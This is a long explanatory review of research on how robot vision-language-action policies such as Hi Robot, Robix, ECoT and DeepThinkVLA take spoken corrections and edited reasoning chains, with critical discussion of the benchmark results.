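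Several generations of vision-language models have followed GPT-4V, so this result is now mainly of historical interest, but it included an early trial of an interjection. When GPT-4V again chose to put the sponge in the bag too soon, the researchers told it in writing that the robot had not picked the sponge up yet. In response, GPT-4V switched to "lower the gripper", but the gripper was already touching the table.

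## Can the robot turn a spoken objection into a new subtask itself?

GPT-4V had to interpret objections without any training on robot data. Hi Robot, which the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence released in February 2025, was trained to interpret them. Several of Hi Robot's developers had also built YAY Robot.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot clearing a table, told to take the trash and leave the dishes. It picks up a plastic bowl, and the user says "that's not trash". Although the remark doesn't name an object or ask for a movement, the high-level policy reads it together with the current camera images, which show what the robot is handling, and writes the subtask "open gripper". The robot puts the bowl back down, and later picks up a chip bag and throws it away.

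### From the remark to the subtask

Both of Hi Robot's policies start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The high-level policy is a version fine-tuned to write subtasks. The low-level policy is π0, a VLA that outputs a short sequence of actions at a time. In the notation of the two-stage formula, they are

π_h(z | I, ℓ) and π_l(A | I, q, z)

Here I is the current set of camera images, ℓ is the user's prompt or remark, z is the subtask, q is the position of the joints and gripper, and A is the next sequence of actions. The low-level policy never receives the user's words, so, unlike in RT-H, its only information about what the user wants comes from z.

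The high-level policy runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks or types. It can also include a reply in the subtask, such as "Sorry!", which a program removes and sends to a speech synthesiser. The reply is a weak sign that the robot has understood, because the policy could apologise and still write a wrong subtask.

In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticize Hi Robot for taking up a new instruction only after finishing its current step. But in Shi and colleagues' description, a remark triggers a new subtask at once. There is still some delay, because the high-level policy has to produce its text before the low-level policy can act on it.

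Once the robot has acted on a remark such as "leave it alone," the user can tell it to return to the previous command. The robot needs this signal because it doesn't determine by itself that the remark no longer applies.

This could cause trouble with remarks that should still apply later. "That's not trash" is still true of the bowl after the robot has put it down. But the high-level policy, as the formula describes it, receives only the current images and text, with no record of its earlier subtasks. If the remark disappears from the text when the old command returns, the policy will again receive images of a bowl and an instruction to collect trash, and it could repeat the mistake. As with an override, the remark is also lost after the session unless someone trains on it later.

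Users can state an objection and let the high-level policy work out the next subtask, which they would have to do themselves with an override. Saying "I'm allergic to pickles" is enough to keep pickles out of a sandwich, provided that the policy correctly infers that it should leave them out.

A robot may not turn a spoken objection into the right subtask, as a comparison in *Hi Robot* illustrates. When the user says "no, not that" while the robot is dealing with a chopstick, Hi Robot apologises and outputs "open gripper". GPT-4o, when used as the high-level policy instead, outputs "pick up chopstick", as does a version of Hi Robot trained on less data. A person overriding the subtask could have entered "open gripper" directly.

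### Inventing the user's side of the conversation

In ordinary demonstrations, nobody interrupts the robot, so Shi and colleagues had a vision-language model invent remarks that could have prompted the robot's actions.

Operators recorded demonstrations by teleoperation, and the developers cut these into skills of about one to three seconds and labelled each one, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce". A program also extracted small movements from the recorded actions, such as "move the right arm to the left", much as RT-H's labelling program does.

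The vision-language model received the camera images from the start of a skill, the skill's label, the labels of the earlier skills in the same recording, and a description of the task. It had to invent something a user might have said that would lead to this skill, along with a reply from the robot.

Suppose the recording shows a robot at a grocery shelf and the label is "pick up KitKat". The vision-language model generates the request "Can you get me something sweet?" and the reply "Sure, I can grab you a KitKat!" In the resulting training example, the high-level policy receives the images and the request, and has to produce the reply and "pick up KitKat".

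Working backwards ensures that the correct answer is always a skill that an operator performed in that scene. If the model had invented a request first and then a subtask to fulfil it, the robot probably couldn't have performed some of the subtasks. The earlier labels keep the conversation consistent, so an invented request for a sandwich takes account of the lettuce and tomato already on it.

Shi and colleagues asked for several kinds of situation to get a wide range of remarks. In some, the user says what the robot should not do. In others, the user adjusts an earlier command as the task develops, or sets a constraint. For instance, when a user mentions being lactose intolerant, the robot replies that it won't put cheese on the sandwich.

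The invented objections are limited because the recordings contain no deliberate mistakes or corrections. An example of "that's not trash" presumably has to use a moment when the operator put something down for another reason, so the camera images would show a normal demonstration rather than a robot that has just done something wrong. Shi and colleagues also created a separate synthetic dataset and trained a separate high-level policy for each kind of task, and they acknowledge that producing useful examples took some prompt engineering.

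### Results on three kinds of task

The trials covered clearing a table, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, on robots ranging from a single arm to a pair of arms on a mobile base. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the scorer did not know which method was running.

Instruction accuracy is the share of the high-level policy's subtasks that fit both the user's request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement. The figures below are percentages from the charts in Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025), with accuracy listed before progress.

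| Source of the subtasks | Table clearing | Sandwiches | Groceries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0 receives the user's words) | 36 / 61 | 34 / 42 | 39 / 28 | 36 / 44 |
| GPT-4o | 35 / 63 | 13 / 56 | 41 / 72 | 30 / 64 |
| Hi Robot | 74 / 77 | 83 / 80 | 72 / 85 | 76 / 81 |
| Expert human | 100 / 82 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 89 |

The first row shows the "flat" policy, which has no high-level policy and so writes no subtasks. The evaluator had to infer what the robot was trying to do from its movements, so the flat policy's accuracy is not strictly comparable with the others.

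In these scores, Shi and colleagues combined trials that tested complicated opening prompts, such as "bus all the yellowish things", with trials that included interjections, such as "leave the rest" or "I also want a KitKat". The rate at which Hi Robot interprets corrections correctly could therefore be higher or lower than its 76% score. The separate evidence on interjections is descriptive. Hi Robot updated its subtasks when users changed their requests, while the flat policy did not react to live feedback.

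GPT-4o scored low for several reasons. It could see the scene and had a list of common skills to choose from, but it tended to lose track once the robot began handling objects. It told the robot to pick up new objects while the gripper was full, labelled everything "plate" or "spoon", and once gave the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

A version of Hi Robot trained without the invented conversations averaged 46 and 39 points lower on the two measures, according to the charts in *Hi Robot*. The first figure is probably for accuracy and the second for progress, in which case this version was no more accurate than GPT-4o. It chose subtasks that suited the images but ignored the user's constraints. A flat policy trained on the invented conversations did better but still trailed Hi Robot by 34 and 19 points, so writing the subtask as a separate step also helped.

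The expert human entered each subtask by hand, so this row is equivalent to a continuous override. The 100% accuracy is not very informative, because the score measures agreement with human intent and a human chose the commands. Task progress is a more useful measure, and it rose from 81% to 89% when the expert replaced Hi Robot's high-level policy. Even with the expert's commands, the robot fell 11 points short of full progress.

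Shi and colleagues conclude from the expert's results that failures come more from reasoning than from movement. This holds when GPT-4o writes the subtasks, where progress was 36 points short of full and the expert recovered 25 of them. But Hi Robot itself was 23 points short in table clearing, and the expert recovered only five. Once the high-level policy is fairly good, interpreting the user's remarks better can't help much unless the low-level policy also improves.

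### Later systems with separate scores for interruptions

ByteDance's Robix is another high-level policy that writes subtasks and spoken replies, and *Robix* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the figures missing for Hi Robot. The team trained the policy partly on synthetic interruptions, such as "Hold on. I still need it", inserted at random points in a task. Under simple rules, the correct response was to stop or change the plan if the robot had not yet grasped an object, and otherwise to return the object to the table and plan again.

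Robix also keeps its earlier reasoning and subtasks in memory, together with the most recent images. It is trained to follow a remark many steps after the user made it, which addresses the risk that the robot will pick up the bowl again.

A separate test of interruptions used 110 examples. Each model received the conversation so far, with no errors in it, and had to choose the next subtask. Another model checked whether the chosen subtask matched one of the acceptable answers.

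| High-level policy | Accuracy on interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.9% |
| Robix 7B, no written reasoning | 91.5% |
| Robix 7B, with reasoning | 84.2% |
| Robix 7B, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 78.6% |
| Robix 32B, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 92.5% |

The test examples came from the same synthetic data as the training examples, so Robix had been trained on the rules for responding, such as putting a grasped object back on the table, while the other models had to guess them. The smallest and simplest version of Robix did almost as well as the largest, which suggests that the test mainly measures knowledge of those rules. On tasks from outside the training data, by contrast, written reasoning improved the 7B model. The 92.5% score is good evidence that a model can learn a fixed way of handling interruptions, but much weaker evidence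 that it can interpret whatever a user says.

In live trials, the gap between Robix and Gemini nearly closed. Fang and colleagues tested the models on five real-world tasks, some with deliberate interruptions, and ran each task four times. A person carried out the subtasks with a handheld gripper so that motor errors would not affect the results. Robix 32B completed 92.6% of the steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 91%, so GPT-4o's poor results in the Hi Robot trials don't show what later general-purpose models can do. However, Gemini sometimes took more than 30 seconds to respond, which is far too slow when someone objects that the robot is about to throw away a bowl.

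When a learned low-level policy replaced the person on three of the tasks, Robix scored 4.3 points higher than Gemini and 28.1 higher than GPT-4o. Part of the reason was vocabulary, since the low-level policy could carry out "put the Oreo into the shopping basket" but not "put the biscuit box into the shopping basket". The user doesn't need to know which wordings work, but the high-level policy still has to produce commands that the low-level policy can carry out.

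The robot also has to choose the right moment to interrupt, since stopping partway through a movement can make it drop what it is holding. *CIRRA* (2026) classifies subtasks by whether the robot can break them off immediately, only at a safe point, or not at all. In 125 real-robot trials where a new instruction arrived mid-task, CIRRA interrupted at the correct moment every time. The best competing system averaged 51.6%. The perfect score follows almost directly from the design, because the same classification determines both when CIRRA interrupts and which moment counts as correct. The trials also excluded cases where the robot failed to grasp an object.

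### When the arm has already committed itself

Even if the new subtask is correct, the arm has to follow it, and this is harder in the middle of a movement than at the start. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 VLA configurations in simulation by changing the instruction partway through a task. The policies averaged 95.8% on the original object-handling tasks, but only 1.6% when the new instruction named a different object.

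One of the 13 was π0, the model that Hi Robot uses as its low-level policy. It fell from 97.6% to zero on these tasks, but reached 57.1% when the object stayed the same and only the destination changed. Hi Robot's version may well do better, because each of its training recordings is cut into short skills, with the command changing many times per recording.

Even a successful response can come too late. In one task, the instruction changed from placing a can of soup to placing some cream cheese. A policy called DM0.5 placed the cheese in all 15 runs, but only after it finished placing the soup. A robot that reacted this way to "that's not trash" would throw the bowl away before turning to the next object.

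The position of the arm explains much of this. Jiang and colleagues stopped DM0.5 and a successor of π0 mid-task, then gave them either the old or the new instruction. In all 40 tests of each policy, it first touched the nearer of the two objects, regardless of the instruction. After the arm had moved back to a neutral position, DM0.5 touched the correct object first in all 40 tests and the π0 successor in 29. *Causeway* (2026) describes a similar effect in another VLA, which could carry out any of ten instructions from the starting position. As it worked on one of them, it became unable to carry out most of those involving other objects.

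When the robot was already holding the wrong object, a simple script that opened the gripper and moved the arm back raised success from 2% to 38% for π0's successor and from 8% to 48% for DM0.5. But the script dropped the object in 49 of 50 trials with each policy, which could break something like a bowl. Liu and colleagues use a gentler method in VITA-E, where the robot reverses its recorded movements back to its starting position and then begins the new task.

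But the robot shouldn't back away every time. When the user wanted the same object in a different place, moving the arm back before the grasp reduced the success of π0's successor from 21 to 16 out of 25 trials. The high-level policy therefore has to work out whether the user still wants the object that the robot is reaching for or holding. For example, the robot should let go of an object if the user says "not that", but not if the user says "not there".

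## What happens when a person's feedback is written into the robot's reasoning?

A subtask such as "open gripper" specifies what the robot should do next but not why. A reasoning chain contains more of the background, including the estimated location of each object and the robot's progress through its plan. If one of these statements is wrong, a person can have it corrected, and the policy then works out the movement from the corrected text.

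The main experiment on such rewrites used embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), a method first released in 2024. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that normally goes straight from image and instruction to action. ECoT training raised OpenVLA's success rate on a set of difficult tasks by 28 percentage points, without any human corrections.

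### Which lines a remark changes

An ECoT chain restates the task, lists a plan, and names the current subtask and the next movement. It also gives the gripper's position in the image and the corner coordinates of a labelled box around each object. The action comes last. To get training examples, Zawalski and colleagues had several existing models extract this information from Bridge V2, a large set of recorded robot demonstrations.

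Suppose that a robot has to put a screwdriver in a bowl, but mistakes a marker pen on the left for the screwdriver. The user says "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". In this invented example, the chain would change as follows:

| Line of the chain | What the robot wrote | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the screwdriver in the bowl | unchanged |
| Plan | Move to the screwdriver, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it | unchanged |
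| Subtask | The screwdriver is not grasped yet. Move to the screwdriver | unchanged |
| Movement | The screwdriver is on the left. Move left | The screwdriver is far away on the right. Move forward and right |
| Gripper position | [112, 140] | unchanged |
| Objects | Screwdriver [30, 120, 70, 140] | Screwdriver [180, 40, 215, 60] |

The user's remark concerns only the screwdriver's location, but two lines have to change, and the remark doesn't contain the new text for either. Someone or something has to convert "back right corner" into image coordinates and into a direction for the gripper to move from its current position.

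Other remarks would change other lines. "You haven't picked it up yet" would change the subtask and the movement. If the instruction was to "put the object used for drinking on the towel" and the robot had chosen a bottle, "I meant the cup" would change the task line and nearly everything after it.

The order of the lines matters too, because the model writes each one on the basis of those before it:

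π(r, a | o, g) = π(r₁ | o, g) · π(r₂ | o, g, r₁) · … · π(r_n | o, g, r₁, …, r_{n−1}) · π(a | o, g, r)

Here r₁ to r_n are the lines of the chain r, and o, g and a are the observation, goal and action, as before. If a person corrected one line and the model continued from there, the later lines could adapt to the correction, but mistakes in earlier lines would remain. Replacing the whole chain with a corrected version r′ avoids this, since the policy then only has to predict the action from π(a | o, g, r′).

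### One interruption and five steps

Zawalski and colleagues tested rewrites on three types of task that ECoT often failed. A person watched the robot and could interrupt once per episode with a remark in ordinary language. ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning chain to take account of the remark, using a prompt given in the paper's appendix. The policy used the rewritten chain for the next five steps, predicting new actions but no new reasoning. It then went back to writing its own chains for the rest of the episode.

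The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. If the interruptions never caused a failure, they turned about 71% of the runs that would have failed into successes. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small experiment. With 25 trials per condition, for example, there would be 8 successes in one condition and 20 in the other, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 comparisons.

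The correction also lasted only five steps. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, report speeds of 1 to 1.2 actions per second for conventional ECoT and 3.5 or more for VLAs without reasoning. At those speeds, five steps take about five seconds at most, and may well take less than two because the policy doesn't have to generate the reasoning chain it is using.

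After the five steps, the policy writes its next chain from the current image and the original instruction. It has no record of the remark, so it could label the marker pen "screwdriver" again. The 80% success rate suggests that this didn't usually ruin the attempt, possibly because the arm had already moved close to the right object. If ECoT tends to go for the nearest object, as the VLAs that Jiang and colleagues stopped mid-task did, moving the arm briefly in the right direction could determine the rest of the episode.

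### What else could explain the improvement

The person knew things that the robot had got wrong, such as where the screwdriver was. Supplying that knowledge is the purpose of a correction, so it doesn't count against the method. But as with RT-H's corrected runs, the person and the policy achieved the 80% together, and the policy's own reasoning didn't improve. *RoboThink* (2026) argues against training reasoning into a policy because this locks the reasoning into the weights, so the policy can't correct kinds of error it has never seen. A rewrite partly avoids this problem because the correct reasoning comes from outside the policy.

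ChatGPT may also have contributed to the improvement. It had to identify which lines the remark affected and make them consistent, and it could have fixed other errors in the chain at the same time. An experiment in which people edited the lines themselves would show how much this step contributes. It would probably also show why the step is useful, since few people would want to type box coordinates while a robot arm is moving.

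Choosing tasks with low scores favoured a large gain, because a policy that already succeeds in 90% of trials can't improve by 48 points. Scores on tasks chosen this way also tend to rise a little when the tasks are repeated, because part of a low score is usually bad luck. Zawalski and colleagues' full evaluation had 14 tasks, and a gain of 48 points on three of them would raise the average by only about 10 points if the other 11 stayed the same. Still, it makes sense to test corrections on hard tasks, because people mostly interrupt robots that are failing.

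A more serious weakness is that Zawalski and colleagues didn't try wrong or irrelevant rewrites. If the gripper is hovering over an empty patch of table and the policy keeps producing the same chain, almost any new text that moves the arm might help, because the camera images would change and the policy could then produce a different chain. A chain that sent the arm to the wrong corner would test this. If success rose nearly as much as with the correct chain, the improvement would have little to do with what the person said.

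Park and colleagues used a control of this kind when they tested movement corrections. They also gave each model inverted corrections, which pointed the wrong way. For the general-purpose VLAs, correct and inverted corrections rescued similar numbers of failed episodes, and one model, InternVLA-M1, did better with the inverted ones. Without the control, some of those rescues would have looked like evidence that the models understood the corrections. ECoT's corrections may well have worked better because they were in its reasoning chain, a kind of text it had trained on, but confirming this would require the same control.

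### What the comparison with other VLAs rules out

Zawalski and colleagues also gave the feedback to OpenVLA and to RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 trained on data from many kinds of robot. Neither model writes a reasoning chain, so the researchers put the feedback in the instruction. Both models improved less than ECoT did. With its corrections, ECoT outperformed both, whether or not their instructions included the feedback.

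This makes it unlikely that pointing out the mistake was enough to make the tasks easy for any VLA. The comparison with OpenVLA is more useful than the one with RT-2-X, because ECoT started from the same model as OpenVLA and differs mainly in its training on reasoning chains. RT-2-X differs in several other ways, including its size and training data.

However, the baselines received the help in a less suitable form than ECoT, which received feedback in the format of its own training data. VLAs normally train on short task instructions, which don't resemble remarks about where something is or what went wrong. According to *RoboThink*, even a properly worded new instruction isn't enough once the robot has started on the wrong task, because the policy can follow it only from familiar situations. Park and colleagues found that a corrector that gave movement instructions during an attempt lowered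 the success of every model except π0, and a version that intervened constantly lowered it substantially for all the models.

The baselines probably also received less information. A rewritten chain can specify the direction of movement and the object's coordinates, which the policy would otherwise have to infer from "the screwdriver is in the back right corner". The smaller gains of OpenVLA and RT-2-X could come from the format of the feedback, its level of detail or the lack of reasoning. A closer comparison would add the same remark to ECoT's instruction and let it write its own chain. If that worked as well as the rewrite, the benefit would come from ECoT's ability to use new information, and nobody would need to edit its reasoning.

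The original instruction was correct throughout, so the ECoT result applies to a robot that has the right task but makes mistakes in carrying it out. If the user had first asked for the wrong tool, the rewritten chain would contradict the instruction the policy was still receiving. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) points out that earlier work of this kind doesn't measure how far a correct chain can make up for a corrupted instruction.

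### Editors other than the person watching the robot

People have also edited the reasoning of language models that don't control a robot. *Vis-CoT* (2025) presents an interface in which users inspect a model's chain of thought and replace faulty steps, which is called grafting. Many of the errors in its user sessions were single arithmetic mistakes or misread constraints, which users could fix before they affected later steps. Compared with using an ordinary chain of thought, users took longer when the model's first answer was right, but were much faster when it was wrong because they didn't have to keep regenerating the whole solution.

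ECoT replaces its reasoning chain about once a second while the arm moves, so a person can hardly check every line as they might with a written problem, which stays the same while they read. The ECoT experiment avoided this by asking the person only for a remark about what the robot was doing wrong.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, removed the person altogether. Their system, TRUST, uses a second model to steer a frozen VLA's reasoning while the VLA is writing it. The second model looks at the camera images and the text so far, then estimates the probability that the finished chain will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST adjusts the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words):

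π_TRUST(w | s) ∝ π(w | s) · exp(β · (v(s, w) − v̄))

Here s is the images and the text so far, w is a candidate token, and π(w | s) is the probability the VLA gives w. The second model's score v(s, w) is the log-odds that the chain will be correct if w comes next, and v̄ is the average score of the ten candidates. β sets the strength of the steering, and Karnik and colleagues set it to 10 for robot arms. If the VLA gives two tokens equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher, TRUST makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

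An automatic editor can also introduce errors. On 730 reasoning chains from a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct chains from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. It corrected 76.1% of the wrong chains (about 134) but introduced errors into 5.6% of the correct ones (about 31). A language model that rewrites a chain based on a person's remark could make similar errors. The success rate in the ECoT experiment reflects any such errors but doesn't show how common they were.

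For Alpamayo, better reasoning led to better driving. TRUST reduced the collision rate by 30.4% on the clips where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the recorded route. For DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, the share of correct statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But its success rate hardly changed over 1,509 simulated episodes. This policy's actions may depend only weakly on its text, so not every robot that writes out its reasoning can be expected to gain from rewriting as ECoT did.

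### Robots that reason only during training

Writing a chain before every action is slow, so Chen and colleagues tested several ways of training a policy on reasoning chains and then running it without them. In one, reasoning dropout, the policy learns to predict actions both with and without a chain. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, this policy matched full ECoT's success rate of about 90% without writing a chain. On a real robot, full ECoT was the most successful, but dropout and another method, reasoning pre-training, both beat a standard VLA and ran about three times as fast as ECoT.

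These results indicate that some of the benefit of reasoning comes from what the model learns in training and doesn't require any text when the robot acts. ECoT's 28-point lead over OpenVLA is therefore weak evidence that the robot's actions depend on the content of the reasoning chain, and the correction experiment has to be judged separately.

If a policy runs without a chain, a person has nothing to rewrite. Whether a developer could turn the text back on depends on the training method. In reasoning co-training, half of each training batch teaches the model to produce chains from images, and the other half teaches it to produce actions from images. Such a model might still write a chain for a person to read, but it never learned to base its actions on one, so there is little reason to expect an edit to work. Reasoning dropout trains a policy to act both with and without a chain. In principle,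 the policy could run quickly without text and accept a written chain only when someone interrupts. Chen and colleagues switched the reasoning on and off to measure its effect on performance, but the same switch could also be used for correction.

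## Do the robot's actions follow the corrected text?

Two 2026 studies edited the reasoning chains of the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, to see whether its actions would change to match. Their results seem to conflict. Inserting a correct chain raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points in one study, but correct reasoning did no better than gibberish in the other.

### How DeepThinkVLA learned to reason

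*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy with 2.9 billion parameters that writes its reasoning chain word by word and then outputs a block of movements all at once. The policy has access to the images and the instruction as well as the whole chain when it computes the movements, so the design doesn't force it to use the chain.

The policy was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate demonstrations with added chains. A large vision-language model wrote the chains for moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model trained on those examples wrote the rest. In the second stage, the policy attempted tasks in simulation, and reinforcement learning made the chains and actions from its more successful attempts more likely. The reward depended on whether the task succeeded, with a small addition for a correctly formatted chain. It did not depend on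 whether the chain was true, so if the bowl ended up on the plate, a chain that wrongly described the gripper as empty received the same reward as an accurate one.

DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 97.0% of episodes on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. A version trained the same way but without chains succeeded in 93.8%. When Yin and colleagues changed the arm's joint limits, DeepThinkVLA's success rate fell by 24.4 points, or by 27.7 if they also hid the chain from it. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the chain relevant to the actions.

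*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes between the functionality and faithfulness of reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the policy's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. The comparisons above mainly concern functionality, and they indicate that having a reasoning chain helps a little. A person who edits the chain also needs to know whether changing the words would change the robot's movement to match.

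### A correct chain under a wrong instruction

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, by Trinh, Akhtar and Azam at the University of Melbourne, tests this by changing the instruction and the chain separately. Its main experiment uses LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks set in one scene with a cabinet, a stove, a bowl, a plate and a few other objects. The robot could do any of the ten tasks there, so the images alone don't show which one the user wants.

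To create a wrong text, a program replaced each object's name with another name drawn at random from a list of 29, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the milk". Trinh and colleagues ran each task 60 times under each of four conditions (600 episodes per condition) and always scored the robot on the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
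| Correct | The policy's own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The policy's own, written under the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | A correct chain, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

The wrong instruction lowered the success rate by 85.8 points, and inserting a correct chain recovered 47.8 of them. Success rose on all ten tasks. The chance of this would be about one in a thousand if the chain made no difference and each task were equally likely to go up or down. The size of the improvement varied widely. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from zero to 10.0%.

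Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues registered a prediction that the chain would be the policy's main source of information about which object to act on, so a correct chain would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the clean runs. The gap was 38.0 points, which falsified the prediction under rules they had set in advance. The policy evidently also took information directly from the instruction. Part of the gap could also come from the difficulty of acting on two contradictory texts, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

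This matters when the user asked for the wrong thing, a case the ECoT correction experiment left out. If other policies behave like DeepThinkVLA, rewriting the reasoning chain would fix only part of the error, and changing the instruction as well would be safer.

When the instruction was correct, a wrong chain lowered performance by 20.8 points, so the chain affected the robot even when the instruction contained everything it needed. The robot did 17.2 points better with a correct instruction and a wrong chain than with a wrong instruction and a correct chain. But ten tasks are too few to test that difference properly, and Trinh and colleagues decided beforehand to report it without a significance test.

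### Did the arm follow the wrong words, or just fail?

A lower success rate could mean either that the robot pursued the object named in the wrong chain or that it just became less reliable. Trinh and colleagues looked at video frames from five episodes in which the instruction was "turn on the stove" and the program had replaced "stove" in the chain.

In three of these episodes, the replacement object (a basket, a moka pot or some milk) was not in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove as usual. In the other two, the replacement was cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot failed both times because it acted on the cream cheese. One of the altered chains ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." In that episode, the robot never touched the stove's knob and was still busy with other objects when time ran out.

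Five episodes of one task can only suggest a pattern. If it holds generally, DeepThinkVLA follows an object's name when it can match the name to something in the scene, and otherwise follows the instruction. The 20.8-point drop would then understate the chain's influence, because most of the names on the list refer to objects that are not there. A person correcting a robot would normally name an object that is present.

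The editing procedure may also have affected the results. After editing a chain, Trinh and colleagues fed it back to the policy, which computed its actions again. Runs with unedited chains skipped this step. They checked the step's effect at only one moment in one run, where reinserting the policy's own chain changed the action values by at most 0.024, compared with 0.126 for a chain with the names swapped. If the extra step itself lowers success, the wrong chain reduces success by somewhat less than 20.8 points and the correct one raises it by somewhat more than 47.8.

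### Object names mattered more than directions

In earlier tests on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with the instruction always correct, Trinh and colleagues had tried other kinds of edit. Swapping object names lowered average success from 95.4% to 87.0%. Several other edits changed it by about one point or less:

- putting the sentences in random order
- reversing directions and similar words, such as "left" and "right" or "open" and "close"
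- replacing half of the tokens with random ones
- having another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrite the chain into a plausible but wrong plan

The result for directions is the most relevant to correction. DeepThinkVLA apparently works out where to move from the images, regardless of any mention of left or right in its chain. Editing the chain to place the bowl on the left would probably not change the movement, but naming a different object might.

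The result for Llama is harder to interpret. It was prompted to refer to the wrong target objects, yet its rewrites lowered performance by only 0.5 points. Trinh and colleagues explain that a plausible rewrite still mentions many of the objects in the scene, so the policy can recover the right one. However, the cream cheese was also in the scene, and naming it seems to have misled the robot. Llama may often have left the true target's name somewhere in the chain, whereas the swapping program removed every mention of it.

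Another test used meaningless filler text, which had almost no effect. An earlier version of the paper describes the filler as replacing the entire chain, but the current version describes it as an addition to the chain. If the filler replaced the chain, DeepThinkVLA doesn't need its chain when the instruction is correct, and swapped names do harm because they mislead it. If the filler was only an addition, the test provides little evidence about whether the policy needs the chain. Replacing every token with a random one did lower success on LIBERO-Goal, from 96.7% to 80.2%, perhaps because random tokens are more disruptive than common filler words.

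The cost of swapped names also depended on how much the robot needed language to identify the task:

| LIBERO suite | What the scene leaves open | Cost of swapped names in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten tasks to do | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | Very little, since eight of the nine scenes have only one task | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

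The figure for Goal differs slightly from the 20.8 points in the main experiment because Trinh and colleagues later rebuilt their software and repeated the runs.

Policies can ignore the instruction in the same way. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that writes no chain, kept its success rate of 89% on the Object suite when the instruction named the wrong objects. Each task in that suite has its own scene, so the policy could have learned which object belongs to which scene. On the Goal suite, where it couldn't do this, the same change reduced its success rate from 41.2% to 8.5%.

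### Better reasoning without better results

Karnik and colleagues propose two measures of whether editing a policy's reasoning is worthwhile. Correctability is how well a monitor can detect and improve wrong reasoning while the policy is generating it. Actionability is how much such corrections change the robot's behaviour in the intended direction, and it can be absent even when correctability is high.

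In these experiments, the corrections came from the researchers' steering system, TRUST, not from a person. TRUST made DeepThinkVLA's claims about the grasp and the next action much more accurate. But in closed-loop tests on LIBERO-Plus, which adds distracting objects to the LIBERO scenes and changes their textures and lighting, the success rate fell from 78.86% to 78.26%.

The steering changed what the arm did in some episodes but did not improve the overall success rate. Out of 1,509 episodes, it turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, a difference small enough to be chance. The policy still failed about a fifth of the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

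Karnik and colleagues then replaced the chains outright. They ran the same 100 episodes with each of eight kinds of text:

| Text that the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own chain | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Own chain, with claims about the grasp reversed | 87% |
| Own chain, with objects misidentified | 87% |
| Own chain, with spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Own chain, with the choice of action reversed | 91% |
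| Gibberish | 90% |
| No reasoning | 91% |

These figures don't show that DeepThinkVLA performs better without reasoning. With 100 episodes, a true difference of up to about 10 points from the score with the policy's own chain could go undetected. But an effect anywhere near the 47.8 points in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* would have been obvious.

The edits changed the robot's movements, but the changes did not match what the edited text said. When Karnik and colleagues reversed the choice of action, for instance from "grasp" to "release", the gripper command differed from the original run in 18.8% of the edited blocks of movement. With gibberish, it differed in 22.2%. None of the edits had a detectable effect on how closely the gripper approached the target object.

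They also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the chain's text. About 81% of the chains included an intention to grasp or release something. In the block of movements that followed these chains, the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the intended direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved 2 mm or less.

Timing may account for many of the cases without movement. A block covers only ten steps, and a chain can mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object, before the gripper needs to close. It is harder to explain why the fingers moved the wrong way more often than the right way. This happened mainly with releases, where the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

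After steering, the fingers' movements matched the stated intention 14.0% of the time and contradicted it 10.4% of the time. This improvement is weak evidence that the gripper had begun to follow the text, because the fingers moved about as often as before and TRUST had changed the intentions stated in the chains. More accurate chains would match the gripper's movements more often even if those movements depended entirely on the camera images.

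### Driving models that do respond to their text

Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model in the same study, was more responsive. In one example, it was approaching a left turn with a yellow arrow, but its reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight, and it planned to continue. When Karnik and colleagues inserted reasoning that identified the yellow arrow, the model planned to slow down and stop. The average error of its best predicted path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

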